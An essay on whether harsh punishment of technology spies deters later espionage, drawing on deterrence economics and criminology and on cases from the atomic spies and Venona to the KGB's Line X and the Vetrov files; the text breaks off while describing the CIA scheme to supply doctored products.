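# Punishment for stealing strategic technology secrets, and whether it has deterred later espionage

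## Who can be punished for espionage, and what deterrence requires

Technological espionage is the secret taking of one state's technical knowledge for the benefit of another. The gravest cases concern strategic technology, which changes the military or economic balance between states, such as nuclear weapons, missiles, stealth aircraft, submarines and advanced chips. The weights of frontier AI models, the numbers that make up a trained model, now belong on the same list, since anyone who copies them can run the model. Since 1946, states have punished such thefts with everything from suspended sentences to execution. One argument for harsher punishments is that they deter future thieves, but whether they can do so depends first on who the thief is.

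A theft of this kind normally involves three parties. The agent, who usually has access to the secrets, supplies them to an intelligence officer. The officer is a salaried employee of a foreign intelligence service and directs the agent. The third party is the state that wants the secrets. A penalty could in principle deter any of the three, but it falls on them very unequally.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, was arrested in 2001, pleaded guilty to fifteen counts of espionage and received a life sentence. He died in prison in June 2023. President George W. Bush expelled fifty Russian diplomats over the affair, and Vladimir Putin expelled fifty Americans in return. *Playing the Same Game*, a 2025 law-review note by Ebert, gives the general rule behind that outcome. Officers with diplomatic status go home without a trial. Courts can try officers who work without diplomatic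 cover and citizens who betray their own country, but only if they are still within reach. States often treat espionage as a political offence, which extradition treaties exclude, so a spy who leaves the country in time may never face a judge.

### Why punishment rests on domestic law

The state that ordered the theft faces little risk of punishment under international law. The Hague rules of 1907 define a wartime spy and require a trial before punishment, but no treaty deals expressly with spying in peacetime, and lawyers disagree about whether it is lawful. Pereira and da Silva (2025), in *The Legality of International Espionage*, conclude that it is, unless diplomats carry it out or are its targets. They rely on the Lotus principle, from a 1927 ruling about a collision between two ships, that a state may do whatever no international rule forbids. Beim (2018), in *Enforcing a Prohibition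 on International Espionage*, argues that most spying is unlawful under *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which the International Court of Justice held that a state can intervene unlawfully in another's affairs without using force.

The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because Beim finds no body that could reliably enforce the prohibition, which leaves only retaliation by the injured state. In the Nicaragua case itself, the United States stayed away from the proceedings, lost, and vetoed the Security Council resolutions that followed.

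Governments have shown little interest in changing this. Ebert lists four failed proposals for no-spying agreements, from Vietnam's approach to China in 1979 to Germany's demand of the United States in 2014. A government cannot call espionage unlawful without condemning its own intelligence service, or claim a right to spy without giving its enemies the same right. States also want the information that spying provides. The American and Soviet arms treaties of 1972, for example, relied on each side's own surveillance to check the other's compliance.

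That leaves domestic criminal law, and nearly every state has made espionage against itself a crime. Prosecutors work with four main kinds of charge:

- Classic espionage is the passing of defence or state secrets to a foreign power. In the United States the main statute is the Espionage Act of 1917, which applies to foreigners operating in the country as well as to Americans.
- Economic espionage concerns trade secrets, which usually belong to companies. The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 distinguishes taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that a foreign government or its agent will benefit (section 1831) from theft of trade secrets with no need for a foreign link (section 1832).
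- Export-control violations consist of sending restricted goods or technical data abroad without a licence, whether or not the material is secret.
- Acting as a foreign agent means working for a foreign government without notifying the host government as its law requires. Here the offence lies in the undeclared relationship, and a prosecutor need not show that any secret changed hands.

The choice of charge affects how much a penalty can deter. Someone who hands over a turbine design may face any of the four charges, depending on who owned the design, what prosecutors can prove about the recipient and how much the government is willing to reveal in open court. A would-be agent therefore cannot easily tell in advance which penalty would apply.

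### The expected penalty

The usual way to think about deterrence is as a bet. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, set out the simplest version. A person earns *y₀* by staying honest and *y₁* by offending, so the gain from the offence is *b* = *y₁* − *y₀*. With probability *p* the authorities catch the offender and impose a penalty worth *F*, where *F* converts prison, disgrace and everything else into money. Offending then yields *y₁* − *pF* on average. For someone indifferent to risk, it pays whenever

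*b* > *p* × *F*.

Suppose a foreign service offers an engineer $200,000, and the engineer thinks the chance of getting caught is one in ten. To deter the engineer, the penalty has to feel worse than losing $2 million. If the engineer thinks the chance is one in a hundred, it has to feel worse than losing $20 million.

The arithmetic suggests a tempting policy. Investigators are expensive and long sentences look cheap by comparison, so a government could let *p* fall and raise *F* to match. The economist Gary Becker worked out when this would succeed. In the fuller model of Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, the offender weighs utilities instead of sums of money:

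*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*),

where *Y* is the income from the offence, including any psychic reward, *f* is the punishment and *U* measures how much the person values each outcome. Raising either *p* or *f* lowers the expected utility of offending. Which matters more depends on attitudes to risk. A given percentage rise in *p* deters a gambler more than the same percentage rise in *f*, and for a cautious person the order reverses. Taken to its limit, with cautious or risk-neutral offenders and no ceiling on punishment, the model implies that a terrible enough penalty would stop all crime at almost no risk of capture. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm summed up the idea as hanging offenders with probability zero.

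No government has managed that. Dhami and al-Nowaihi show that the result holds even when people misjudge small probabilities and feel losses more sharply than gains, so something else must explain the failure. They list several possible explanations from earlier work: some offenders like risk, courts sometimes convict the innocent, societies refuse to impose extreme penalties because they seem unfair, and some people do not respond to penalties at all.

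Three of the model's assumptions are more doubtful than the rest when applied to spies. One is that offenders have some idea of their chance of being caught. Becker does not require perfect knowledge, but offenders' estimates have to change when the real chance changes, or a government gains no deterrence by raising it. It is hard to see how a spy's estimate would change in this way. American investigators identified Hanssen only after a former Russian intelligence officer sold them information for $7 million, and no agent can calculate the chance that someone inside the service buying the secrets will betray him.

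In the model, deterrence also requires the offender to regard capture as a real possibility. If the offender believes *p* is zero, then *pF* is also zero, however severe the statutory penalty.

Deterrence also assumes that whoever decides on the offence bears the punishment. In espionage, the punishment falls on the agent. An officer under diplomatic cover risks little more than being sent home and, as Ebert notes, a reprimand for professional incompetence. When an agent is imprisoned, the state loses a source and perhaps faces the expulsion of some officers and a few weeks of strained diplomacy, but the stolen secrets may be worth years of research. Lengthening the agent's sentence from ten years to thirty hardly changes what the state stands to lose or gain. It can deter the state only indirectly, by making agents scarcer or more expensive.

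### What research on ordinary crime finds

Criminologists have tested the certainty and severity of punishment separately, and have found that the chance of capture deters far more than even draconian punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a digest from the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, summarises these findings from a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. Short sentences may deter, but making long ones longer has at best a very modest effect, partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. On capital punishment, the digest cites the National Academy of Sciences, which found that existing research cannot show whether executions raise, lower or have no effect on the homicide rate.

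In *Deterrence*, a later review, Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail got many people to pay their court-ordered fines. In California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more, people with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than a comparable group with one, though the cost of those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. The other three studies found no notable effect on offending. Heavier federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Offending in Florida did not drop noticeably at 18, when adult penalties begin. Young men in a national survey raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points on reaching the age of majority, but there was no convincing sign that they changed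 their behaviour. Nagin concludes that the first stretch of punishment deters and that each further stretch adds less, possibly nothing once sentences are already long.

Nagin also narrows the familiar claim about the certainty of punishment. Punishment requires capture, prosecution, conviction and sentencing, and almost all the evidence concerns capture. Capture may deter partly because arrest alone brings disgrace, the loss of a job and trouble at home, whatever the court does later. The effect of speed is less settled. A paper on perceptual deterrence from the research firm NSI (2024) ranks speed second, behind certainty and ahead of severity, while Nagin points out that it has received little study and that its effect is ambiguous even in theory.

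### Why spies may differ

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to espionage, because much of the evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime comes from visible policing. Nagin argues that police deter mainly by being present where a crime might happen, and that better investigation afterwards probably does little to raise the risk of capture. Catching spies depends heavily on such investigation. A wartime episode suggests that policing may also matter less for hidden crimes. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud changed less. Espionage looks more like fraud because it happens out of sight and the victim may not notice for years.

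Agents with access to strategic technology usually have careers, clearances and reputations to lose. If much of the deterrent effect comes from the disgrace of being arrested, a credible chance of capture might deter an engineer more than a car thief.

The best direct evidence on how spies think comes from Project Slammer, a US government study. MITRE, the American research organisation that later analysed the data, reports in its summary, *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*, that project staff interviewed 45 convicted American spies between 1985 and 1998, for an average of 14 hours each. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) describes men, most of them volunteers, who felt cut off from the consequences of their actions. They saw espionage as victimless and thought security rules did not really apply to them. Several of their beliefs bear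 directly on *p*. They found safeguards easy to get round, and took this as a sign that the information could not be very important. The polygraph was the only security measure that worked consistently. Most had conceived of spying only after they were in a position of trust, so vetting at hiring would have come too early.

The interim report found that some of the spies grew tired or frightened and thought about confessing, but they saw no way to do so without heavy punishment, and even asking seemed too dangerous. Harsh penalties can therefore keep agents working for a foreign service after they no longer want to spy. The report suggested that the authorities consider making it easier for such people to come forward.

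Everyone interviewed had committed espionage, so the interviews cannot show how many others considered it but were deterred by the prospect of prison. MITRE had also not yet collected comparison data on trustworthy employees. The interviews are good evidence that some people do not consider severe penalties when deciding whether to spy, but they do not show how common such people are.

### Deterrence and incapacitation

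General deterrence is the effect of a punishment on people other than the person punished. Incapacitation prevents further offences by keeping the offender away from the means of committing them. Both reduce crime, and criminologists have found it very hard to separate their effects. Nagin faults two generations of studies of imprisonment and crime rates for conflating the two, and most of those studies could not establish whether punishment was affecting crime or the reverse.

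The distinction is sharper for spies than for burglars. An arrest almost always incapacitates a spy, who loses the job, the clearance and access to documents on the same day. Most of this benefit comes before sentencing and would last without a long prison term, because a convicted spy won't be given another clearance. Prison adds some protection when the spy remembers valuable information and could still pass it on, but it does nothing about material already handed over.

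General deterrence would have to show up among people who never faced arrest, such as employees who turn down an approach and would-be volunteers who never come forward, or in a service that stops trying. Beim doubts that prosecuting a spy has much effect on the sending state, but admits that there is little empirical evidence either way. After Syria executed the Israeli spy Eli Cohen in the 1960s, Israel went on sending its own agents there. Beim reasons that a small country may run short of officers it is willing to lose, but faces no similar limit on the number of foreign citizens it can try to bribe. A service that loses one agent in a laboratory can look for another in the same building, and the first agent's punishment works as a deterrent only if the second person refuses because of it.

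## The atomic spies and Soviet recruitment after their sentences

In May 1946 a British court sentenced the physicist Alan Nunn May to ten years in prison for giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The sentence did not deter Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the American bomb and had every reason to follow the case, because he was committing the same offence. When he confessed in early 1950, he said he had passed information from mid-1942 until about a year earlier, according to his interrogator's account in Spartacus Educational's *The Trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg*.

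Like Hanssen, neither physicist could have worked out his chance of capture. Nunn May had given a Russian in Montreal uranium samples and a report on atomic research. Time's *Worse Than Murder*, a news story of April 1951, recounts that he came under suspicion after Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in 1945 with an armload of files. Fuchs came under suspicion after American codebreakers read old Soviet telegrams.

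*The Rosenberg Trial* (Kobrick, 2013) describes the chain of arrests that followed Fuchs's confession. In May 1950 the confession led the FBI to Harry Gold, the chemist who had carried Fuchs's secrets to a Soviet officer. Gold's description of another source pointed to David Greenglass, who had been an army machinist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Greenglass named his brother-in-law, the engineer Julius Rosenberg. By late August the FBI had also arrested Ethel Rosenberg, who was Julius's wife and Greenglass's sister, and Morton Sobell, an engineer who had studied with Julius.

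| Defendant | Part in the espionage | Sentence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | Gave uranium samples and a report to a Soviet contact | 10 years | Left prison in 1952 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Passed bomb research from Los Alamos and Britain | 14 years | Left prison in 1959 and moved to East Germany |
| Harry Gold | Carried material from Fuchs and Greenglass | 30 years | Left prison on parole in 1966 |
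| David Greenglass | Passed notes and sketches from Los Alamos | 15 years | Left prison on parole in 1960 |
| Morton Sobell | Passed military secrets unrelated to the bomb | 30 years | Left prison in 1969 after more than 17 years |
| Julius Rosenberg | Recruited and ran a network of engineers | Death | Died in the electric chair on 19 June 1953 |
| Ethel Rosenberg | Knew of Julius's spying; historians dispute how far she helped | Death | Died in the electric chair on 19 June 1953 |

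The penalties bore little relation to the damage. Kobrick reports that leading atomic scientists later judged that Julius Rosenberg's atomic information had little value. Fuchs, by contrast, had given Moscow a physicist's account of the bomb. Sobell, whom nobody accused of passing atomic secrets, received as long a sentence as Gold. Anatoli Yakovlev, the Soviet officer who had collected the material in New York, was indicted with the Rosenbergs but had already left the country.

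### Fourteen years or death

Treason carried the death penalty in both Britain and the United States, but it meant helping an enemy, and the Soviet Union had been an ally during the war. Prosecutors therefore had to use other laws, which had very different maximum penalties. Britain charged Fuchs under the Official Secrets Act, which capped his sentence at 14 years. The English judge told Fuchs that he was giving him the maximum, according to *United States v. Rosenberg* (Kaufman, 1953), the ruling in which the Rosenbergs' trial judge, Irving Kaufman, refused to reduce their sentences.

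The American Espionage Act of 1917 allowed the death penalty for spying in time of war, whichever foreign country received the secrets. It applied in this case because the United States was at war with Germany and Japan in 1944, when the conspiracy began. The only alternative to death was a prison term of up to 30 years, and Kaufman noted that a prisoner serving 30 years could apply for parole after ten.

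A newer law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, might have saved the Rosenbergs. It allowed a judge to impose a death sentence only if the jury recommended it and the spy had intended to injure the United States. Lawyers raised this point in the last week of the appeals, and Justice William Douglas halted the executions so that lower courts could consider it. Two days later the Supreme Court overruled him by six votes to three, and the Rosenbergs were executed that evening.

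The executions were also a poor guide to the punishment later spies would face. Kaufman pointed out that he could not have imposed the same sentences for peacetime espionage, and Congress did not extend the death penalty to peacetime cases until 1954, a year after the Rosenbergs died.

### What Kaufman expected punishment to achieve

In *Sentencing of Ethel and Julius Rosenberg*, Kaufman (1951) told the couple that their crime was worse than murder. He blamed them for the Korean War and its casualties, which he put at more than 50,000. He also had the ambitious aim of deterring both ideological and paid spies, and wanted the sentence to establish that traffic in military secrets "must cease".

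By January 1953 Kaufman was more guarded. He wrote that judges and penologists might disagree about whether capital punishment deters, but that the espionage laws rested on the belief that a spy's death would serve as an example to others. In the same passage he predicted that spies would remain a threat as long as a foreign nation gave them an incentive. That is a large concession, because an execution in New York did not change the incentives Moscow could offer.

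Kaufman also argued for incapacitation, writing that the Rosenbergs would resume their devotion to the Soviet Union if they ever went free. But devotion alone would not have made them useful. Julius had lost his own access to secrets in 1945, when the army dismissed him for hiding his Communist Party membership, and he had since depended on friends who worked on defence projects. After a public trial, no friend with a security clearance could have associated with him.

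President Eisenhower shared Kaufman's hope of deterring others. In a letter to a Columbia University professor, he worried that mercy would make democracies look weak and encourage more espionage (*Eisenhower Explains His Reasons for Resisting Clemency for Julius and Ethel Rosenberg*, 1953). He also feared that sparing Ethel because she was a woman would lead Soviet services to use women as spies. They had already done so during the war, when Lona Cohen, an American, carried secrets from Los Alamos, according to *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a documentary history from the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service. Cohen and her husband Morris escaped the arrests of 1950, and a British court convicted them of espionage in 1961.

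### The threat of death as a way to get names

Officials also wanted to use the threat of punishment to make spies talk. Two days after Julius's arrest, the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, suggested to the attorney general that proceeding against Ethel "might serve as a lever". Myles Lane, one of the prosecutors, told Congress's atomic energy committee that convicting her would help to break her husband. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to threaten Julius with the death penalty for the same reason. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Rosenberg Trial* (2018) mentions, without endorsing, reports that the government offered the couple prison instead of execution if they confessed.

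The Rosenbergs named nobody. Kaufman held their silence against them, writing that they preferred the glory of martyrdom.

Pressure had more effect on the Greenglasses, but it produced unreliable evidence. Prosecutors repeatedly warned David Greenglass and his wife, Ruth, that they could charge her if the couple did not tell everything they knew. Shortly before the trial, Ruth said for the first time that Ethel had typed up David's notes about the bomb. David supported her story in court, but in 2001 he admitted that he had lied to protect Ruth. Kobrick considers the testimony, which was the main evidence against Ethel, almost certainly false. The government never charged Ruth.

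Kaufman justified Greenglass's lighter sentence by arguing that uncovering other spy rings depended on members who recanted. Other courts did not reward confession so clearly. Gold confessed, testified at several trials and received 30 years, five more than prosecutors had requested. Sobell admitted nothing and received the same term. Gold's cooperation may have helped him win parole, but he left prison less than three years before Sobell. Gold's case would have given a Soviet agent in the 1950s little encouragement to come forward.

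### The spies who never stood trial

Several people who gave Moscow atomic secrets were never tried. The FBI questioned Theodore Hall, who had worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, in 1951 and let him go. Melita Norwood, a secretary at a British metals research association, passed on papers about atomic research. She was publicly exposed only in 1999, at the age of 87, and the authorities decided not to prosecute her. George Koval, an American-born agent of Soviet military intelligence who had worked at bomb-programme sites, sailed for Europe in 1948 and returned to the Soviet Union.

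Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two engineers in Julius Rosenberg's network, fled to the Soviet bloc in 1950. Under new names, they designed computers for the Soviet military and helped found Zelenograd, the country's centre for microelectronics. The arrests ended their spying in New York but also pushed them to take their electronics training to the Soviet defence industry.

Benson and Warner write that in October 1949 Moscow began advising Americans who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to escape through Mexico. Julius gave Greenglass $5,000 to flee, according to Kaufman, but Greenglass stayed. Sobell reached Mexico City, where the authorities seized him and drove him to the border. These agents' chance of being punished depended heavily on whether they left in time.

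#### Why the decrypted cables stayed out of court

Hall stayed free largely because of how the FBI had found him. It had identified him through Venona, an American project to read Soviet telegrams. Soviet clerks used a codebook to turn each message into numbers, then added random digits from a pad. They were supposed to use each page of the pad only once, so that nobody without the pad could read the messages. But in early 1942, the Soviet cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages.

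The duplicates gave codebreakers a way in. Suppose that clerks enciphered two coded messages, *m₁* and *m₂*, with the same random digits, *k*. Subtracting one intercepted telegram from the other removes the random digits:

(*m₁* + *k*) − (*m₂* + *k*) = *m₁* − *m₂*.

The remainder depends only on the two coded messages, so it reveals patterns in the code. Analysts recovered the random digits piece by piece and then rebuilt the codebook. They eventually read parts of more than 2,900 telegrams sent between 1940 and 1948. Most agents appeared under cover names, which the FBI tried to match to real people by following up details such as a job or a wife's name. It identified Fuchs because one message quoted a scientific paper he had written.

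The government kept the telegrams out of court partly to protect the method. Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, was the first person arrested on a Venona lead, in 1949. At her trial an FBI agent could say only that a reliable confidential informant had led the bureau to suspect her, and her convictions were later overturned on appeal. Benson and Warner think the FBI probably could not have made a case against Hall without revealing Venona.

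The telegrams would have made weak evidence anyway. In February 1956 Alan Belmont, the FBI's third-ranking official, advised against using them in prosecutions. *Cables Coming in From the Cold*, The Nation's sceptical review of the Venona releases, quotes his reasons. Defence lawyers would object that the messages were hearsay, many had gaps, and codebreakers might later revise almost any translation. Cover names could also be matched to the wrong person. The FBI first identified the agent "Antenna" as Joseph Weichbrod, who was the right age, had a Communist background, had worked for the Army Signal Corps and had a wife named Ethel. Further investigation showed that Antenna was Julius Rosenberg.

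By then, Soviet intelligence knew more about the secret codebreaking project than American juries did. William Weisband, a linguist who worked beside the codebreakers, had probably told the Soviets about it in the 1940s. His only punishment was a year in prison for failing to appear before a grand jury. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was also a Soviet agent, regularly received the project's translations from late 1949. Benson and Warner still find the secrecy understandable, because the Korean War had begun and officials did not want to concede any advantage in codebreaking.

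The secrecy may also have harmed Ethel Rosenberg. A Soviet officer had reported in a 1944 telegram that she knew about her husband's work but did not work herself, because of her health. The jury never learned of the telegram. The public learned about Hall only when Venona was released in the 1990s, so his escape from prosecution could not have emboldened other Americans. Soviet intelligence, however, could see that an agent the FBI had identified was still free.

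### Recruitment after the executions

Americans went on spying for Moscow. Robert Lee Johnson, an army sergeant in Berlin, offered his services in 1953, the year the Rosenbergs were executed. Nelson Drummond, a navy clerk in London, began in 1957, and William Whalen, an army officer on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, in 1959. Jack Dunlap, a sergeant at the NSA, was selling documents by 1960. John Walker, a navy communications specialist, began later in the 1960s and went undetected until 1985. All but Johnson began after Congress made peacetime espionage a capital offence. These cases don't show how many others refused, but Moscow clearly still had willing agents in sensitive posts after the executions.

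Benson and Warner reach a similar judgement about the Soviet side. Close surveillance did not stop Soviet officers, even those based in embassies, from meeting agents and working with some success. They saw nothing in what Western services later learned to suggest that Soviet intelligence had become less capable or less aggressive. Their view carries some weight because they had access to the records of the American agencies trying to catch these officers.

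Britain imposed much longer sentences in the 1960s. In March 1961 a court convicted the Portland ring, which had taken secrets from a naval research establishment working on underwater weapons. Harry Houghton, a clerk who spied for money, and his girlfriend Ethel Gee each received 15 years. Their Soviet controller, known as Gordon Lonsdale, received 25 years but went home in an exchange in 1964. The ring's communications ran through the London home of Helen and Peter Kroger, who received 20 years each. The Krogers were actually Lona and Morris Cohen, who had fled the United States as the FBI closed in on the Rosenberg network. They were working for Moscow again after two of the network's members had been executed.

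Weeks later George Blake, an officer of the British foreign intelligence service MI6, received a 42-year sentence. The Official Secrets Act still capped each offence at 14 years, but the judge ordered Blake to serve three terms one after another. He served about five and a half years before he escaped from prison in 1966 and reached the Soviet bloc.

John Vassall, a clerk at the Admiralty, spied for the Soviet Union throughout these trials. In the mid-1950s, when he worked at the British embassy in Moscow, Soviet officers had photographed him with other men and threatened to expose him. Homosexual acts were a crime in Britain, which strengthened the threat. Police arrested Vassall in September 1962, more than a year after Blake's sentence, and he received 18 years in prison. He may have feared exposure more than a prison sentence he would face only if caught.

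Soviet recruitment in Britain also continued after Blake was sentenced to 42 years in prison. Frank Bossard, an official who worked on guided missiles, began selling secrets in 1961, the year of the Portland and Blake trials, and was sentenced to 21 years in 1965. Geoffrey Prime, who later worked for Britain's codebreaking agency, offered his services to Soviet intelligence in 1968.

### From party members to paid agents

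Soviet services changed the kind of agent they relied on. During the war they had recruited heavily from the American Communist Party, whose members often spied out of conviction. Benson and Warner write that after 1950 Soviet officers apparently received orders to keep away from the party, and that these officers told agents to avoid open contact with Communist causes. By 1953 the FBI no longer regarded the party as a serious espionage threat, though it still thought Moscow might find recruits there.

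Studies of motives fit this account, although they cannot date the change precisely. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for the US Defense Department (Herbig 2017), reports that money was a motive for 41 per cent of the Americans who began spying between 1947 and 1979, but it has no wartime group for comparison. Taylor and Snow (2010) find that money and disgruntlement were growing as motives among American spies while ideology was fading. Blake is a prominent exception. In 1951, while a prisoner in North Korea, he offered himself to Soviet intelligence out of conviction, not for money or because of blackmail.

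The timing of the change does not fit well with harsh sentences as its cause. If they had caused it, the change should have come after them and been stronger in the United States than in Britain. The KGB, the main Soviet civilian intelligence service, began to take direct control of party-run agents during the war. In 1945, after the army dismissed Julius Rosenberg for hiding his party membership, Soviet officers told him to keep a low profile, and he resumed active spying only in 1946 or 1947. Soviet agents in Washington took precautions after Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Moscow, went to the FBI in late 1945. All this happened before any American court had sentenced an atomic spy.

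The British cases support the same conclusion. Until 1961, the heaviest British sentence for atomic espionage was Fuchs's 14 years, yet by then Moscow had already turned to Houghton, who wanted money, and Vassall, whom it could blackmail. A few cases cannot settle the matter, but they make it hard to attribute the change in Soviet recruitment to the American executions, since it also occurred in Britain, which did not execute atomic spies.

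The risk of exposure explains more of the change in Soviet recruitment than the sentences do. Party networks were productive because their members trusted one another, but that trust also let one member expose many others. Bentley knew far more about other agents than her work required. In 1950 Gold led the FBI to Greenglass, and Greenglass led it to Rosenberg, in about two months. A paid agent who knew only one Soviet officer could betray far less.

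Government screening then made party members less useful to Soviet intelligence. A presidential order in 1947 created loyalty boards throughout the federal government and treated membership of listed groups, including the Communist Party, as a sign of disloyalty. Even Communists willing to risk prison were of little use if they could not get sensitive jobs. Punishment also played some part, though it was for political activity rather than stealing secrets. Between 1949 and 1957 the government convicted a dozen party leaders of advocating its violent overthrow, and in 1951 the party moved partly underground, which hastened its decline.

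Communism was also losing its appeal. The party had lost perhaps a third of its members after Stalin's pact with Hitler in 1939, and more left after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev condemned Stalin's rule in 1956. The later departures help explain why Soviet officers did not resume recruiting from the party once the prosecutions had eased, though they came too late to explain the orders to avoid it.

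The sentences could still have raised the price of recruiting agents. Soviet intelligence had once relied on believers but increasingly had to pay, and an agent who feared prison had a reason to ask for more. But it had paid believers too. Gold gave Greenglass $500 for information about the bomb, and Greenglass later received another $5,000 to flee. The shift towards paid agents does not by itself show how much of the price reflected fear of prison and how much reflected the shortage of people willing to spy for communism.

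## Soviet technology collection under Line X and the Farewell documents

In the late 1970s the Soviet government set aside about half a billion rubles a year, worth some $1.4 billion, to obtain Western documents and equipment. By then it was paying traders, front companies and the intelligence services of its East European allies as well as individual agents. According to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), a few American officials suspected an organised effort, but nobody documented it until 1981, when the KGB colonel Vladimir Vetrov began passing files on it to France. Gus Weiss, an economist on the staff of the US National Security Council, helped plan the American response.

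### How requests became thefts

The fullest public description of the system is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It lists no author, but the CIA probably prepared it. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at this when he sent out a copy and remarked that the recipient might find the graphics and style familiar (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

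Engineers in twelve industries requested Western documents or equipment, and the Military-Industrial Commission, which brought together the ministers in charge of arms production, compiled their requests into a list. Entries had a priority and a budget, and many named the company, or even the person, that had the item. In the late 1970s, for example, three ministries jointly requested memory devices, which Soviet industry had trouble making reliably, for a cruise-missile computer, and the commission ranked the request among its most critical. The commission assigned the entries to the collecting agencies. After the items arrived, the ministries estimated how much money and time they had saved, and the commission reported the results to the Communist Party's leadership every year.

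The KGB collected technology through Directorate T, which the government created in 1970. The directorate had about 1,000 officers. The nearly 300 posted abroad made up Line X, and most were trained scientists or engineers who posed as science attachés or trade officials. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, had no such specialist branch and expected all of its roughly 1,500 officers abroad to collect technology. For five defence industries, it probably filled between two and ten times as many requests as the KGB.

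About 90 per cent of the 100,000 collected documents that reached Moscow each year were unclassified, and most of those were under no other restriction, so no penalty for espionage could have deterred people from collecting them. Better relations with the West in the 1970s also made collection easier. Weiss describes a Soviet agricultural delegation of 100 people, about a third of them known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

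Soviet and East European intelligence services supplied about 90 per cent of the material Soviet evaluators considered most significant, and Western governments probably restricted about three-quarters of it. Some came from the kind of agent Moscow had come to rely on after the war. The CIA's April 1982 assessment, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), describes William Bell, an American radar engineer in financial trouble. A Polish intelligence officer posing as a businessman paid him $110,000 over three years for more than 20 highly classified reports, including one on radar for the B-1 and stealth bombers.

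A separate programme bought factory equipment in bulk, often through private traders who hid its destination. Richard Mueller, a West German, at one time ran more than 75 companies and met his Soviet customers in Moscow. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Sweden and West Germany seized much of one shipment in late 1983, but Mueller was still wanted two years later.

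### How much the Soviet Union obtained

The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that between 1976 and 1980 Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests and obtained over 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents. By the early 1980s, more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year were drawing on Western technology. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years of radar development for their own aircraft. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A processor as the KR580IK80A. According to the 1982 assessment, the chip-making equipment Moscow had acquired could, if combined, meet all of its military's needs for high-quality microelectronics.

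The 1985 report acknowledges that Soviet managers had reason to inflate the savings, but it calls the totals conservative. The Reagan administration also had reason to publicise the figures, because it wanted tighter export controls. A 1982 newspaper story, *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says*, noted broad agreement that the collection effort was massive, but continuing debate about how much it had damaged American security.

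The two main accounts also appear to disagree about the success rate. Weiss writes that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, while the 1985 report says that collectors met only about a third each year, even counting partial successes. They may both be right. Weiss describes what one service had achieved by the time Vetrov's files arrived. The other figure covers all collectors in a single year, and requests that they failed to meet stayed open. If collectors filled a third of the open requests each year, the share filled after three years would be

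1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70.

That is only an illustration, since the easiest requests probably went first, but it shows that a modest annual rate could produce Weiss's total.

### Vetrov's offer to France

The KGB posted Vetrov, an engineer, to Paris in 1965. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) reports that in 1970 he drove drunk into a light pole and asked a friend, Jacques Prévost, to help him hide the accident. Prévost worked for both a French electronics company and the DST, France's counterintelligence service. Vetrov then returned to Moscow, where he evaluated what Line X sent home. In 1980, disillusioned with Soviet life and perhaps resentful about his career, he contacted Prévost and offered to spy.

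Vetrov chose the DST, which normally worked only inside France, because he believed that the KGB had penetrated the French foreign intelligence service and that a Soviet agent there could betray him. He could not calculate his chance of capture, but he could lower it by avoiding that service. The penalty did not stop him, although as a KGB colonel he must have known how severe it could be.

From the spring of 1981, Vetrov met the wife of a French military attaché in a Moscow market and swapped shopping baskets with her. He never asked for money. The French code-named him Farewell. Weiss counts 4,000 documents in the material he handed over, while Oleson counts about 4,000 pages. The files contained the names of more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations and over 100 leads for identifying people Line X had recruited. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about the source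 in July 1981, and the CIA soon received the files.

Contact ended in February 1982. Vetrov was sitting in a parked car with his mistress when another KGB officer knocked on the window. According to Oleson, Vetrov thought he was about to be arrested, stabbed the man to death and tried to kill the woman, who survived. A court sent him to prison for the killing. The KGB learned of his spying only later, after he wrote an incautious letter to his wife, and executed him.

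The dates are uncertain. Oleson puts the execution in January 1983, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997) dates the stabbing to November 1982 and the execution probably to late 1983. In both accounts, the KGB caught the man who had exposed its technology network only after he committed an unrelated crime.

### Doctored products

Vetrov's files included a list of what Line X still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to the CIA's director, William Casey, that American intelligence supply those items itself, altered so that they would pass inspection and fail later. This was an alternative to the obvious response, which was to expel the officers Vetrov had named and arrest their agents. The CIA ran the sabotage operation abroad, the FBI handled it at home, and American companies helped to prepare the goods.

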